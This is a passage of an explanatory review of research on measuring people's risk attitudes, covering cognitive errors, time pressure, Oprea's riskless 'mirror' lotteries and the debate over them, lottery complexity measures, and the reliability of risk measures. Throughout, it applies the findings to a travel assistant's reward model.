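By contrast, Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, analysed 62 correlations from 30 studies and found no credible link between cognitive ability and risk aversion. On their account, people with lower scores make more errors, and the design of most tasks makes those errors look like caution. For example, one widely used list has 20 rows, each offering a choice between an even chance of 300 dollars or nothing and a sure amount that rises from 0 to 190 dollars down the list. A risk-neutral person takes the gamble in the first 15 rows. Someone who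 answers at random takes it in 10 rows on average, the same number as an attentive, risk-averse person with a $\rho$ of about 0.4.

The error account can also explain the weak average link Lilleholt found, if most tasks are built like this list. Against this account, Lilleholt found that the link did not consistently vary with the share of a task's questions that allowed a risk-averse answer, across gains, losses and mixed gambles. But the studies differed in many other ways, which could hide such an effect. Andersson and colleagues' Danish experiment is stronger evidence for the error account, because the same people looked more or less cautious depending on which list they filled in.

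Lilleholt also checked whether payment mattered, because a few studies had found the link only when the gambles were hypothetical. Payment made no consistent difference.

### Choosing in a hurry

Able and less able people differ in many ways, so experimenters get a cleaner test by imposing mental load themselves. For example, they ask people to memorise a long number while choosing, or give them only a few seconds to answer. Load or time pressure has made people more cautious in some experiments, bolder in others, and neither in others.

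Olschewski and Rieskamp (2021), in *Distinguishing three effects of time pressure on risk taking*, explain why the percentage of risky choices alone can't show whether time pressure changes people's attitude to risk. Suppose people choose the riskier of two gambles 40 percent of the time without time pressure and 45 percent with it. They may have become more willing to take risks, or they may be making more mistakes, which would also move the figure towards 50.

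To tell these apart, Olschewski and Rieskamp used a model with separate quantities for attitude and noise. A gamble's utility is its expected value plus its standard deviation multiplied by $\beta$, which is negative for risk-averse people:

$$U = EV + \beta \cdot SD$$

The probability of choosing gamble $y$ over gamble $x$ is then

$$P(y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{U(y) - U(x)}{\theta}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and a larger $\theta$ means noisier choices.

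For example, an even chance of 20 francs or nothing has an expected value and a standard deviation of 10 francs. Someone with a $\beta$ of −0.2 values it at 8 francs. If $\theta$ is 4, this person chooses it over a sure 9 francs 40 percent of the time. The figure rises to 45 percent if $\beta$ moves to −0.15, and also if $\theta$ doubles to 8. A second question, with a sure amount of only 6 francs, can distinguish the two changes. With the original $\beta$ and $\theta$, the person takes the gamble 69 percent of the time. The change in attitude ($\beta$) would raise that to 73 percent, but the added noise ($\theta$) would lower it to 60 percent.

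In the first of their two experiments, 43 current and former students in Basel chose between the same 120 pairs of gambles twice, with 30 seconds per choice in one round and 2 seconds in the other. Two seconds was slightly more than people in a pretest had needed to say which of two sure amounts was larger. Across the experiments, people made more risky choices under time pressure. In the model, lower consistency accounted for this, with no systematic change in $\beta$. Slightly more people also used shortcuts, such as comparing only single outcomes of the two gambles.

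Three earlier experiments put a load on people's working memory instead of limiting their time. They covered risky choices, choices between sooner and later rewards, and strategic games. In all three, the load mostly made people's choices less consistent and had less effect on their preferences.

The evidence for a real change in attitude comes from a larger study. In *The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking*, Kirchler, Andersson and colleagues (2017) tested about 1,700 people in Sweden, the United States and Austria. Each question offered a choice between a sure gain and an even chance of a larger gain, or between a sure loss and an even chance of a larger loss. Some people had to answer within 7 seconds, while others had to wait 7 or 20 seconds before answering. The table gives the percentage of choices in which people gambled.

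| Experiment | Gains, after waiting | Gains, hurried | Losses, after waiting | Losses, hurried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 73.0 | 64.6 | 34.7 | 43.3 |
| United States | 78.8 | 69.0 | 54.0 | 62.8 |
| Austria, first | 52.2 | 45.3 | 44.5 | 52.5 |
| Austria, second | 59.4 | 59.5 | 39.5 | 45.3 |

Hurried people usually gambled less on gains and always gambled more on losses. Noise could explain some of this, because several of the figures move towards 50 percent, as they would if people chose more randomly. But it doesn't explain the American losses well, because that figure moves away from 50 percent, or the first Austrian experiment, where both figures cross 50 percent. Kirchler and colleagues estimated noise separately from attitudes and found more of it under time pressure. They conclude that hurried people are also more risk averse for gains and more risk seeking for losses.

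However, hurry may not be the cause. The second Austrian experiment included a group with no time limit and no enforced wait. This group gambled on losses 45.4 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as the hurried group. Only the people who had to wait 20 seconds behaved differently. For gains, the unconstrained group gambled more often than both other groups, which neither hurry nor the enforced wait explains well.

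A developer should therefore expect less consistent answers from a distracted or hurried traveller, and should fit the amount of noise separately from the risk attitude. Questions about delays, which are losses, need more care, because travellers might answer differently if the assistant made them pause first instead of letting them tap straight away.

### Gambles without the risk

Mental load and time pressure are external factors that make a task harder, but a gamble may be hard to evaluate even for someone with plenty of time. This is hard to prove, because if someone says that a 90 percent chance of 25 dollars is worth only 18 dollars to them, nobody can tell whether they dislike the risk or misjudged the value.

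Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, removed the risk from lotteries but kept the difficulty of valuing them. Participants saw a description of 100 boxes, for example 90 containing 25 dollars and 10 containing nothing. Under one rule, the computer would open a single box at random and pay its contents, so the boxes were a lottery with a 90 percent chance of 25 dollars. Under the other rule, it would open every box and pay the total divided by 100, which was 22.50 dollars for certain. Oprea calls this a deterministic mirror of the lottery.

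A mirror carries no risk and has exactly one correct value, so someone who values this one at 18 dollars can't be expressing a dislike of risk.

The main experiment had 184 online participants. Each valued 12 sets of boxes under both rules, using price lists in which the alternative was usually a sure amount that rose a dollar at a time. Eight of the sets tested the fourfold pattern, which helped inspire prospect theory. In this pattern, people overvalue small chances of gains and undervalue large ones, and do the reverse for losses. Four of these sets involved gains and four involved losses, with 10, 25, 75 or 90 boxes containing the prize or the loss.

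Participants showed the fourfold pattern with lotteries, as expected, and showed it 97 percent as strongly with mirrors. On average, they overvalued 10 boxes of 25 dollars and undervalued 90 such boxes, even when all the boxes would count.

Loss aversion also appeared when there was no risk of loss. In one task, half the boxes each took away 10 dollars and the other half each paid some amount. Under the mirror rule, anyone should accept the boxes once that amount exceeds 10 dollars. Someone who refuses when it is 14 dollars turns down a certain gain of 2 dollars. Participants often turned down such gains, and their apparent loss aversion was about 80 percent as strong as with lotteries.

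People who misvalued mirrors more also tended to depart further from expected value with lotteries. The correlation was 0.68 for the overall size of the errors and 0.62 for errors in the direction prospect theory predicts. Oprea classified 82 percent of participants as showing the predicted pattern in mirrors and only 14 percent as showing it in lotteries alone.

Making the arithmetic easier, with 4 boxes instead of 100, had little effect, so Oprea thinks people take shortcuts to avoid the effort of setting up the problem at all. Paying students five times as much weakened the patterns. The fourfold pattern in mirrors fell to 82 percent of its strength in lotteries, and loss aversion fell to 54 percent. Having people state a value directly instead of filling in a list changed their answers about four times as much as removing the risk did.

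If Oprea is right, a reward model based on prospect theory may be fitting parameters to people's mistakes. The delivery robot's owner, who seemed to give a 1 percent risk of collision a weight of 5.7 percent, might just find it hard to put a value on a 1 percent chance of anything, and have no special fear of rare accidents.

### Confusion, carelessness or complexity

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu re-analysed the data in 2025 and concluded that the experiment had confused people. The research blog Data Colada sets out their case. Before the main tasks, participants answered four questions about each rule. Given 50 boxes containing 16 dollars each and 50 empty ones, they had to say how likely they were to receive 16 dollars, 8 dollars, 4 dollars or nothing. Under the mirror rule, 8 dollars is certain. Across all of Oprea's samples, 75 percent of participants got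 at least one of the eight answers wrong on the first try.

The remaining quarter valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts, but their median valuation of each mirror was at or close to the correct amount. For these people, the pattern seemed to disappear without the risk.

Banki and colleagues also looked for answers that make no sense under either rule, such as a higher value for 10 boxes of 25 dollars than for 90 such boxes. About 21 percent of Oprea's participants gave such answers, compared with about 3 percent in earlier experiments. Even among those who made no mistakes on the comprehension questions, 12.4 percent did.

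Careless answers can produce the fourfold pattern because, as in the price lists discussed earlier, they average out near the middle of the scale. Suppose the list runs from nothing to 25 dollars. If 20 percent of people answer at random and everyone else gives the correct value, the average for 10 boxes is

$$0.8 \times 2.50 + 0.2 \times 12.50 = 4.50$$

and the average for 90 boxes is 20.50 dollars instead of 22.50. The group seems to overvalue small chances and undervalue large ones, although no individual has that tendency. The same carelessness would produce Oprea's correlations, since people who stop paying attention will misvalue lotteries and mirrors alike.

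In this example the median stays at the correct value while the average moves, and much of the argument depends on that difference. Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, points out that even among participants who made no comprehension errors, the average valuation of every mirror departs from the correct amount in the direction that prospect theory predicts. About 75 percent of all departures are in that direction. On this view, the median does not show a skew that affects most of the distribution.

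The skew doesn't show that people were using a shortcut rather than guessing. If someone picks a value at random between nothing and 25 dollars, it will be too high 90 percent of the time for 10 boxes and 75 percent of the time for 25 boxes. Random answers would therefore be at least as lopsided as the ones Oprea found.

Oprea has better evidence that people understood the rules. The comprehension questions were meant to teach, so people could keep trying until they got the answer right. The error rate on the mirror questions fell by more than half from the first to the last, and only 10 percent of participants consistently answered as if mirrors were lotteries. People who made more errors in training also departed further from expected value, to a similar degree with lotteries and mirrors. If they had only mistaken mirrors for lotteries, their valuations of lotteries should have been unaffected.

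That last finding suggests carelessness in both tasks, which is close to what the critics believe. Oprea describes it as people saving effort on a complex problem, and Data Colada describes it as measurement error. Both agree that such errors can look like an attitude to risk and that experimenters have paid too little attention to them, but they disagree about how common the errors are in simpler experiments. Data Colada thinks they matter much less there.

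Another comment, Sohn's (2025) *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, questions the method of asking for values. It reports that 55 percent of people gave 90 boxes of 25 dollars a lower value than 10 boxes when both were mirrors. Random guessing would produce that order about half the time. Sohn's 55 percent is much higher than Data Colada's 21 percent, so the two tests probably differ in substance. People who passed Sohn's test valued mirrors much closer to the correct amounts.

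Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that people can misvalue mirrors and lotteries in similar ways, but argues that attitudes to risk are still attitudes to risk even if they share features with other preferences. Kahneman and Tversky had based prospect theory on general principles of perception, such as the way people judge brightness or temperature relative to what they are used to. They expected the same patterns where there was no risk, and thought these patterns led to unacceptable choices.

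Part of this disagreement is about the meaning of "preference". Oprea uses the word only for what would make a person better off, while most economists use it for whatever a person's choices reveal. In the more common sense, prospect theory can describe people's preferences accurately even if every departure from expected utility is a mistake.

For an assistant that asks people to choose between two tickets, the most relevant experiments are those that used simple choices instead of valuations. Their results conflict. Oprea cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which people chose almost identically between lotteries and between mirrors. Data Colada cites one by George Wu in which people took more risk for unlikely gains than for likely ones when choosing between lotteries, but showed no such difference with mirrors.

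The participants in Oprea's main study may be a fair guide to an assistant's customers, whichever side is right about economics experiments in general. They were members of the public answering unfamiliar questions on a website, and they had a 20 percent chance of being paid for one of their answers, whereas a traveller setting up an app has no chance of payment.

### What makes a lottery complicated?

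A developer who wants to avoid hard questions could identify them with the complexity index in *Quantifying Lottery Choice Complexity* (Enke and Shubatt, 2023). Enke and Shubatt gave people a task with right answers, offering a fixed bonus for picking whichever of two lotteries had the higher expected value, across 2,220 pairs. They then worked out which features of a pair predicted mistakes, and used the predicted error rate as the index.

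The index assumes that whatever makes expected values hard to compare also makes it hard for people to work out which lottery they prefer, since both tasks involve combining outcomes with probabilities. It does not assume that people are risk neutral.

Mistakes were more common when lotteries had more outcomes, larger payouts, possible losses or probabilities that came in several stages. The best predictor by far was a measure Enke and Shubatt call excess dissimilarity. It is the average gap between the two lotteries when each is lined up from worst outcome to best, minus the difference in their expected values.

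The long-layover ticket takes 14 hours with probability 0.4 and 16 hours otherwise, while the short-layover ticket takes 8 or 20 hours with the same probabilities. The average gap is 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.8 hours. The expected values are equal, so the excess dissimilarity is also 4.8 hours. If the alternative to the long-layover ticket instead takes 15 or 17 hours, the average gap and the difference in expected value are both one hour, so the excess is zero. The traveller can see without any arithmetic that the long-layover ticket is better whatever happens.

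The theory in *Similarity and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024) suggests the same. In this theory, for a given difference in value, two options are easier to compare when they have more in common. They are also easier to compare when one is closer to being better in every respect.

These results are a problem for anyone measuring attitudes to risk. A choice between two tickets with equal averages and very different spreads is a good test of a traveller's attitude, but it is also hard. If a developer removed every hard question, only those on which cautious and bold travellers agree would remain.

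Enke and Shubatt applied their complexity index to about one million choices between lotteries, covering 11,000 problems. People contradicted themselves more often on repeated questions when the problem was more complex (a correlation of 0.56). From the simplest to the most complex problems, the rate of contradiction rose by 35 to 39 percentage points, and so did the rate of choosing the lottery with the lower expected value. Letting the noise in a standard model depend on complexity improved its fit by 14 percent, more than adding all the components of prospect theory did.

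Other researchers define the complexity of a single lottery, apart from any comparison. Dong and Mononen (2026), in *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk*, study people who value a lottery at its expected utility minus a cost that depends only on how the probabilities are divided up. In the simplest version, which the economist Indira Puri proposed, the cost depends on the number of possible outcomes:

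$$V = \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i) - \kappa(n)$$

Here $n$ is the number of outcomes and $\kappa$ is the penalty for having that many to consider. Other versions use entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over outcomes, regardless of how similar the outcomes are.

Both versions ignore the distance between outcomes. Principi (2026), in *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity*, instead defines complexity as how badly a single outcome summarises the lottery. If $d(x, y)$ is how different outcomes $x$ and $y$ seem to the person, the complexity of a lottery is

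$$C = \min_x \sum_i p_i\, d(x, x_i)$$

For amounts of money or hours of travel, the best summary is the median, and $C$ can be the average distance from it. The table shows the three measures for the two tickets and for a version of the long-layover ticket that splits the 16-hour outcome into two nearly identical ones.

| Ticket | Number of outcomes | Entropy | Average distance from the median (hours) |
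|---|---|---|---|
| Long layover: 14 hours (40%) or 16 (60%) | 2 | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| Long layover, divided: 14 hours (40%), 15.9 (30%) or 16.1 (30%) | 3 | 1.09 | 0.8 |
| Short layover: 8 hours (40%) or 20 (60%) | 2 | 0.67 | 4.8 |

On the first two measures, the divided ticket is the most complex option and the other two options are equally complex. On Principi's measure, the short layover is six times as complex as either version of the long layover.

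Whether a developer can separate complexity from risk depends on the measure of complexity. If complexity means the number of outcomes, the developer can split one outcome into two near-copies, which hardly changes the risk, and see whether the lottery becomes less attractive. This test doesn't help if complexity means distance from a single outcome, as it does for Principi. On that measure, spreading a lottery's outcomes further apart around the same average usually makes it more complex and never makes it less so. A dislike of complexity is then a form of risk aversion, and Principi calls it a "cognitive component" of a person's attitude to risk. A developer could not tell from choices between lotteries alone how much of the aversion came from the effort of evaluating them.

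*Measuring Choice Difficulty* (Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues, 2026) shows that simpler signs of difficulty, such as how consistent or confident a traveller is, can mislead developers. It compares the randomness of a person's choices, the person's confidence in having picked the better option, and how well the person can expect to do. In general, knowing any two of these tells you nothing about the third.

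This is because consistency and confidence concern how often someone is right, while the value of a decision also depends on how much they lose when they are wrong. A traveller who picks the better ticket 90 percent of the time but loses 10 hours with each mistake loses an average of one hour per booking. One who is right only 80 percent of the time but loses one hour with each mistake loses an average of 12 minutes. Chambers and colleagues find that the three measures do agree under some common assumptions about noise, including those behind the logit model.

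Pooling different people's answers can also make differences in taste look like difficulty in comparing options. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) gives an example from an experiment on snacks. KitKat beat M&M's in 84 percent of choices, and M&M's beat fruit snacks in 58 percent, yet KitKat beat fruit snacks in only 61 percent. This pattern could arise because chocolate and fruit are hard to compare, but it could also arise if everyone had firm preferences and 39 percent of people preferred fruit snacks to KitKat. In data on snacks and on judgements of images, Si finds that differences between people explain the patterns better than difficulty does.

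A company that pooled its customers' answers about tickets could make the same mistake, by treating a split between cautious and bold travellers as a sign that the question was hard. Enke and Shubatt's finding about repeated questions does not have this problem, because it concerns people who change their own answers when asked the same question again.

### Do people dislike complicated options?

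Difficulty might make people choose erratically or avoid the difficult option. These two effects have different consequences for a reward model, and the evidence is divided on which one occurs.

Enke and Shubatt tested whether complexity makes choices noisier or makes people averse to complex gambles, and found far more support for noise. They explain that noise can look like aversion because errors pull the rate at which people choose a gamble towards 50%. As a gamble becomes more complex, a risk-neutral person therefore chooses it less often if it is good and more often if it is bad. An experiment that offers mostly good gambles will then appear to show an aversion to complexity even if people have none.

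Olschewski and Rieskamp expected that people short of time might choose the simpler gamble, such as a sure amount or one with round numbers and even odds, but participants did not do so systematically. Olschewski and Rieskamp also mention an earlier study in which only half of the participants regularly favoured simpler gambles.

Other research has found a real dislike of complexity. Principi cites several experiments in which people undervalue complex lotteries. In work by Geoffroy de Clippel and colleagues, for example, people react cautiously to a complex problem, as if they were unsure of the odds. Dong and Mononen cite field evidence that some people buy simple two-outcome bets even when a cheaper alternative would leave them at least as well off in every case. Noise less naturally explains a whole market in such bets.

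A dislike of complexity could also be mistaken for caution in insurance choices. Dong and Mononen consider a policy with a deductible, which is the part of any loss that the customer pays. Suppose the possible losses are 100, 300 and 500 dollars. With a deductible of 310 dollars, a customer who has a loss pays 100, 300 or 310. With a deductible of 300, the last two outcomes merge, so the customer has one fewer to think about. Someone who dislikes complexity might pay noticeably more to lower the deductible from 310 to 300 dollars than from 320 to 310. An analyst who looked only at the premiums would conclude that the customer was very risk averse.

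Some people may well mostly make errors, while others mostly avoid complicated options. It would be hard to tell which from a questionnaire with only a handful of questions.

### What the reward model learns

Complexity that only adds noise can bias a reward model's estimate of someone's risk attitude in either direction. Suppose a gamble is worth 2 dollars more to someone than the sure amount on offer. In the Bradley–Terry model, if each dollar is worth one point, they choose the gamble 88 percent of the time. If a more complicated gamble with the same value makes them a quarter as sensitive to the difference, they choose it 62 percent of the time. A model that assumes equal noise for both questions estimates that the second gamble is worth only 50 cents more than the sure amount, and treats the missing 1.50 dollars as aversion to risk. If both gambles were worth 2 dollars less than the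 sure amount, the same model would estimate a taste for risk.

The developer can reduce this bias by letting the noise vary with complexity, as Enke and Shubatt did, and by offering as many bad gambles as good ones. Neither step helps if the traveller actually dislikes complicated options.

Take the earlier question in which a traveller chooses between a certain 14-hour journey and one that takes 8 hours with probability $p$ and 20 hours otherwise. A risk-neutral traveller should be indifferent when $p$ is 0.5. Suppose this traveller finds uncertain journeys so tiresome to evaluate that they would accept an extra hour of travel to avoid it. They become indifferent when

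$$8p + 20(1 - p) + 1 = 14$$

which gives $p = 0.58$. This is close to the 0.61 of the traveller whose burden grows with the square of the hours, and who really is risk averse. A reward model fitted to the answers would treat the two almost alike.

A mirror question could tell them apart. The developer would describe a journey of guaranteed length, equal to $p$ times 8 hours plus $(1 - p)$ times 20 hours, and find the $p$ at which the traveller is indifferent between it and the 14-hour journey. The risk-averse traveller would now accept 0.5, because nothing is uncertain. The risk-neutral one would still want 0.58 if the description is as tiresome as before. The gap between a person's answers to the two questions would then roughly estimate their attitude to risk. The estimate would be rough because some travellers would misread the question and, as Oprea warns, lotteries may be harder to evaluate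 than their mirrors.

Without such a correction, the assistant would treat the tiresomeness of the question as a lasting part of the traveller's preferences. The assistant can average journey times instantly, so a traveller who has delegated the booking no longer has to. Yet it would choose the certain 14-hour journey over a ticket with a 55 percent chance of taking 8 hours and a 45 percent chance of taking 20, because under the fitted model the chance of the 8-hour journey must be at least 58 percent. This would add an average of 36 minutes to each such trip for the risk-neutral traveller, without saving them any effort.

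## Do a person's answers agree across tasks, over time and with behaviour?

A developer who corrects a traveller's answers for effort or carelessness assumes that the answers reflect a real attitude to risk. If they do, the traveller should look about equally cautious on two different tasks, and on the same task a few months later. Their scores should also be somewhat related to the risks they take in daily life. Clatterbuck and colleagues' last objection to hypothetical choices was that different methods give different results.

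To test how well people's answers agree, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) pooled surveys that had measured the same people's attitudes to risk more than once (*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*). Their data cover 358 measures and 579,114 respondents in 57 samples.

### Three kinds of measure

With a propensity measure, people rate how willing they are to take risks, in general or in one area of life such as health. With a frequency measure, they report how often they do something risky, such as drinking alcohol. A behavioural measure is a score from a standard task, such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a virtual balloon. The Holt–Laury list is a behavioural measure, and a set of questions about imaginary airline tickets would be one too.

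The table shows the reliability (the share of variation that is not random error) of each kind of measure and the average correlation between two measures of the same kind. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean none.

| Kind of measure | Example | Reliability | Correlation within the kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity | Rating of one's own willingness to take risks | 0.61 | 0.41 |
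| Frequency | Drinking occasions in the past week | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Behavioural | Share of risky choices in a lottery task | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Measures of different kinds agreed even less. The average correlation was 0.15 between propensity and behavioural measures, 0.06 between propensity and frequency measures, and 0.02 between frequency and behavioural measures. Across all pairs of measures, the average was 0.17.

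To estimate reliability from repeated answers, researchers have to separate error from real change, since someone who has had children between two surveys may have become more cautious. Bagaïni and colleagues used a model in which the correlation between two answers given $t$ years apart is

$$r(t) = R\,\bigl[1 - c\,(1 - s^t)\bigr]$$

Here $R$ is the reliability, $c$ is the share of the real differences between people that can change, and $s$ is how much of that share carries over from one year to the next. At $t = 0$ nobody has had time to change, so only measurement error keeps the correlation below 1. If $c$ were 0.5 and $s$ were 0.8, ratings with a reliability of 0.61 would have a correlation of about 0.4 with the same people's ratings five years later. An assistant would therefore have to repeat even good questions every few years.

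Frequency measures varied widely around their average reliability, from 0.18 for ethical risks to 0.91 for smoking. Behavioural measures had low reliability in every area, from 0.21 for insurance to 0.33 for investment. A lack of real payoffs can't alone explain this, because some of the behavioural tasks had real payoffs and others had hypothetical ones.

### How many tasks would be enough?

If a score is the sum of a person's true attitude and an unrelated random error, the correlation between the score and the attitude is the square root of the score's reliability. A reliability of 0.25 gives a correlation of 0.5, or less if the task also consistently measures something else, such as skill at arithmetic.

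A correlation of 0.5 between scores and attitudes is not much use for telling people apart. If both follow normal distributions, the task correctly identifies the more cautious of two randomly chosen people 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The scores also exaggerate how unusual people are. If travellers make 5 safe choices on average and one of them makes 8, the best guess at that traveller's average over many similar lists is 5 + 0.25 × 3 = 5.75. An assistant that assumed the average was 8 would treat a fairly ordinary traveller as one of the most cautious.

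Averaging over several tasks reduces the error. If $k$ comparable tasks each have a reliability of $R$, their average has a reliability of

$$R_k = \frac{kR}{1 + (k-1)R}$$

*An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* (2025) gives 0.8 as a common benchmark for test–retest reliability. With $R = 0.25$, reaching 0.8 would require averaging 12 tasks. Comparing two people's averages would then correctly identify the more cautious person 85 percent of the time. With $R = 0.61$, averaging three self-ratings would be enough to reach 0.8.

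Twelve tasks could require well over a hundred questions, because most of the behavioural measures in the data combine several choices. If each task were a ten-row list, the traveller would have to make 120 choices before booking a flight.

The formula also assumes that every task measures the same attitude equally well and that the errors are independent. Errors from slips of the finger may be independent, but errors from the pull towards the middle of a list are not. Twelve copies of the Danish list that makes careless people look too cautious would give a very consistent score, but it would still make them look too cautious.

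The first condition is harder to meet. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 39 measures to 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin over a full day. Six months later, 109 of the adults took them all again. Scores on the same behavioural task correlated 0.46 on average between the two sessions. By the formula, five tasks with that correlation would be enough.

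But two different behavioural tasks correlated only 0.08 with each other. A developer would need about 46 such varied tasks to measure what they have in common at a reliability of 0.8. Five rounds of the balloon game would give a dependable score for that game, but the score might be a poor guide to choices between lotteries. Frey and colleagues ranked everyone from boldest to most cautious on each behavioural task, and the rankings agreed hardly better than random ones.

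### Noisy measures of one thing, or measures of different things?

Low correlations could mean that the tasks measure one attitude badly or that they measure different attitudes. If two measures have reliabilities $R_1$ and $R_2$, and the underlying traits correlate at $\rho$, the correlation a researcher observes is

$$r = \rho\sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

Two tasks with a reliability of 0.25 can therefore have a correlation of at most 0.25, even if they measure the same thing. The average correlation of 0.20 between behavioural measures is close to this maximum. Propensity and frequency measures could correlate up to about 0.60, but their average correlation was 0.06, so noise explains little of their disagreement. These comparisons are rough because they treat hundreds of different measures as if they all had the average reliability.

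Bokern, Linde and colleagues (2023), in *The Convergent and External Validity of Risk Preference Elicitation Methods*, measured the effect of noise more directly. In May and June 2020, 4,282 Dutch employees and self-employed people completed two online surveys. They filled in three types of price list and divided 75 euros between a sure early payment and a later one that was often risky. They also rated their willingness to take risks in general and with their money, career and health. One person in five received real money for a randomly drawn decision.

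Most of the measures came in two versions. If the errors in the two versions are independent, people's scores on them correlate only because of real differences between people. The researchers can therefore use this correlation to estimate how much of each score is noise, and what the score's correlation with another measure would be without that noise.

| Measures compared | Raw correlation | Corrected for noise |
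|---|---|---|
| Different types of price list | 0.29 to 0.45 | 0.60 to 0.88 |
| Price lists and the budget task | 0.20 to 0.22 | 0.30 to 0.39 |
| Different self-ratings | 0.35 to 0.62 | 0.53 to 0.94 |
| Paid tasks and self-ratings | 0.07 to 0.26 | 0.11 to 0.39 |

People's answers to different price lists agree quite well after correcting for noise, but the correction may overstate the agreement. Someone who always switches near the middle of a list, whatever it contains, makes the same error on every list, and the method counts that habit as part of the person's attitude to risk.

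This result seems to clash with one from Bagaïni and colleagues, who studied why some pairs of measures agree more than others. The average reliability of the pair explained less than 1 percent of the variation in agreement. Whether the two measures concerned the same area of life explained 11.2 percent, and whether they were of the same kind explained 7.5 percent. The team took this as evidence that poor reliability is not the main reason measures disagree.

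Both findings can be true, because noise can greatly weaken the correlation between two measures without explaining why some pairs agree more than others. Suppose two price lists each have a reliability of 0.25 and their underlying traits correlate at 0.8, while two self-reports each have a reliability of 0.60 and their traits correlate at 0.1. The formula gives an observed correlation of 0.20 for the lists and 0.06 for the self-reports. The noisier pair agrees more, so reliability is a poor guide to agreement here. Yet removing the noise would raise the lists' correlation from 0.20 to 0.80, and the self-reports' only from 0.06 to 0.10. Across hundreds of measures on topics from insurance to drug use, differences in what people are reporting affect agreement far more than differences in noise.

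So asking more questions of the same type should give a developer a much better estimate of how the traveller answers that type of question. It will do less to close the gap between tasks and self-ratings. In the Dutch data, the correlation between the two never exceeded 0.39, even after correction for noise. Frey and colleagues made the same kind of correction and also found that the gap remained.

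Agreement seems to depend heavily on format, even among lottery tasks. Bokern and colleagues describe a British study in which two versions of the Holt–Laury list with different stakes correlated 0.67, while correlations between different types of task ranged from 0.12 to 0.19. *What are we measuring when we measure risk attitudes?* (Crosetto, 2022) combined data on 17,321 people from experiments around the world and found no correlation between tasks above 0.35. Those data include Frey and colleagues' experiment, so the two results are not independent. Agreement fell further when Crosetto converted people's answers into a risk-aversion parameter, the form a system would need.

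### Health, money and driving

A person may take risks when skiing but avoid them with savings. If attitudes to risk differ this much between areas of life, a good measure of someone's attitude in one area would not help an assistant in another.

*Individual Risk Attitudes* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2011) analysed a survey of about 22,000 adults in Germany. People rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, first in general and then for driving, money, sport and leisure, career and health. The correlations between these ratings ranged from 0.46 (money and health) to 0.61 (career and risks in general). One weighted average of the six ratings, chosen to capture as much of their variation as possible, accounted for about 60 percent of it.

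The six ratings have a substantial element in common, but less than the 60 percent figure suggests. One component would account for about 17 percent of the variation even if the ratings were unrelated, and an average correlation of 0.52, about what the survey found, is enough to raise that to 60 percent. People also gave all six ratings on the same scale in the same interview, so a habit of choosing high or low numbers would add to the common element.

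Frey and colleagues found a smaller general factor in their more varied set of measures. Their model explained 31 percent of the variation in scores, and the general factor accounted for 61 percent of that, or about 19 percent of the total. Narrower factors for areas such as health, investment and traffic accounted for the rest of the explained variation. The general factor was stable, with a correlation of 0.85 over six months, but it came almost entirely from self-reports and explained little or nothing of what people did in the behavioural tasks. Choices between lotteries had their own factor, which was less stable over time. The model required this factor to be uncorrelated with the general one.

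People's level of caution also varied between areas of life. The Germans in Dohmen and colleagues' survey rated their willingness to take risks at an average of 3.6 for their careers and 2.4 for their finances. An assistant that applied someone's attitude to money to their choice of job would therefore be too cautious on average. Air travel is not among the 14 areas of life that Bagaïni and colleagues distinguished, so there is little evidence on which of them would best predict someone's attitude to risking a missed connection.

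### Which measures track what people do?

Scores that agree with each other may still not predict behaviour. To test whether self-ratings predict choices involving real money, Dohmen and colleagues asked another 450 German adults the general question. The same people filled in a euro version of the 20-row list described earlier, in which the sure amount rises by €10 in each row, and each had a one-in-seven chance of being paid.

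People who rated themselves as more willing to take risks gambled more. For each extra point on the scale, people chose the gamble in about 0.6 more rows on average, so they held out for a sure amount about 6 euros higher. The relationship was statistically significant but weak. Among people who gave the same rating, switching points had a standard deviation of about 65 euros, which implies a correlation of only about 0.2 between the rating and the task.

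In the main survey, the ratings also correlated with risky behaviour in daily life. The table shows how many percentage points more likely each behaviour was when a rating was one standard deviation higher. The figures control for age, sex, height, parents' education, income, wealth and debt.

| Willingness to take risks | Owning shares (34% do) | Being self-employed (8%) | Smoking (29%) |
|---|---|---|---|
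| In general | 2.9 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| With money | 11.7 | 1.3 | −0.3 |
| In one's career | 3.5 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| With health | 2.3 | 1.2 | 6.0 |

The general rating was related to all three behaviours, but the rating for the matching area was always the better predictor. The financial rating had no significant relationship with smoking. In a hypothetical choice in the same survey, people said how much of 100,000 euros they would put into an asset that would either double or halve in value. Their answers predicted who owned shares but not who smoked or worked for themselves. This suggests that hypothetical choices can help predict behaviour, provided that the question resembles the behaviour.

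A weakness of these results is that the same people supplied both the ratings and the reports of their behaviour. Someone who likes to appear bold might exaggerate both, and the two would agree even if neither were accurate. Research on impulsivity, a related trait, provides some evidence against this. Frey and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which self-reports correlated about 0.5 with reports by others who knew the person, compared with about 0.1 for behavioural tasks.

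The Dutch study gives better evidence because Bokern and colleagues could link their participants to official records of savings, investments, debts and employment. The self-ratings still predicted behaviour well. People who rated their willingness to take financial risks one standard deviation higher were 11 percentage points more likely to own investments, which 30 percent of the sample did. People who rated their willingness to take career risks one standard deviation higher were 12 points more likely to be self-employed, from a base of 35 percent.

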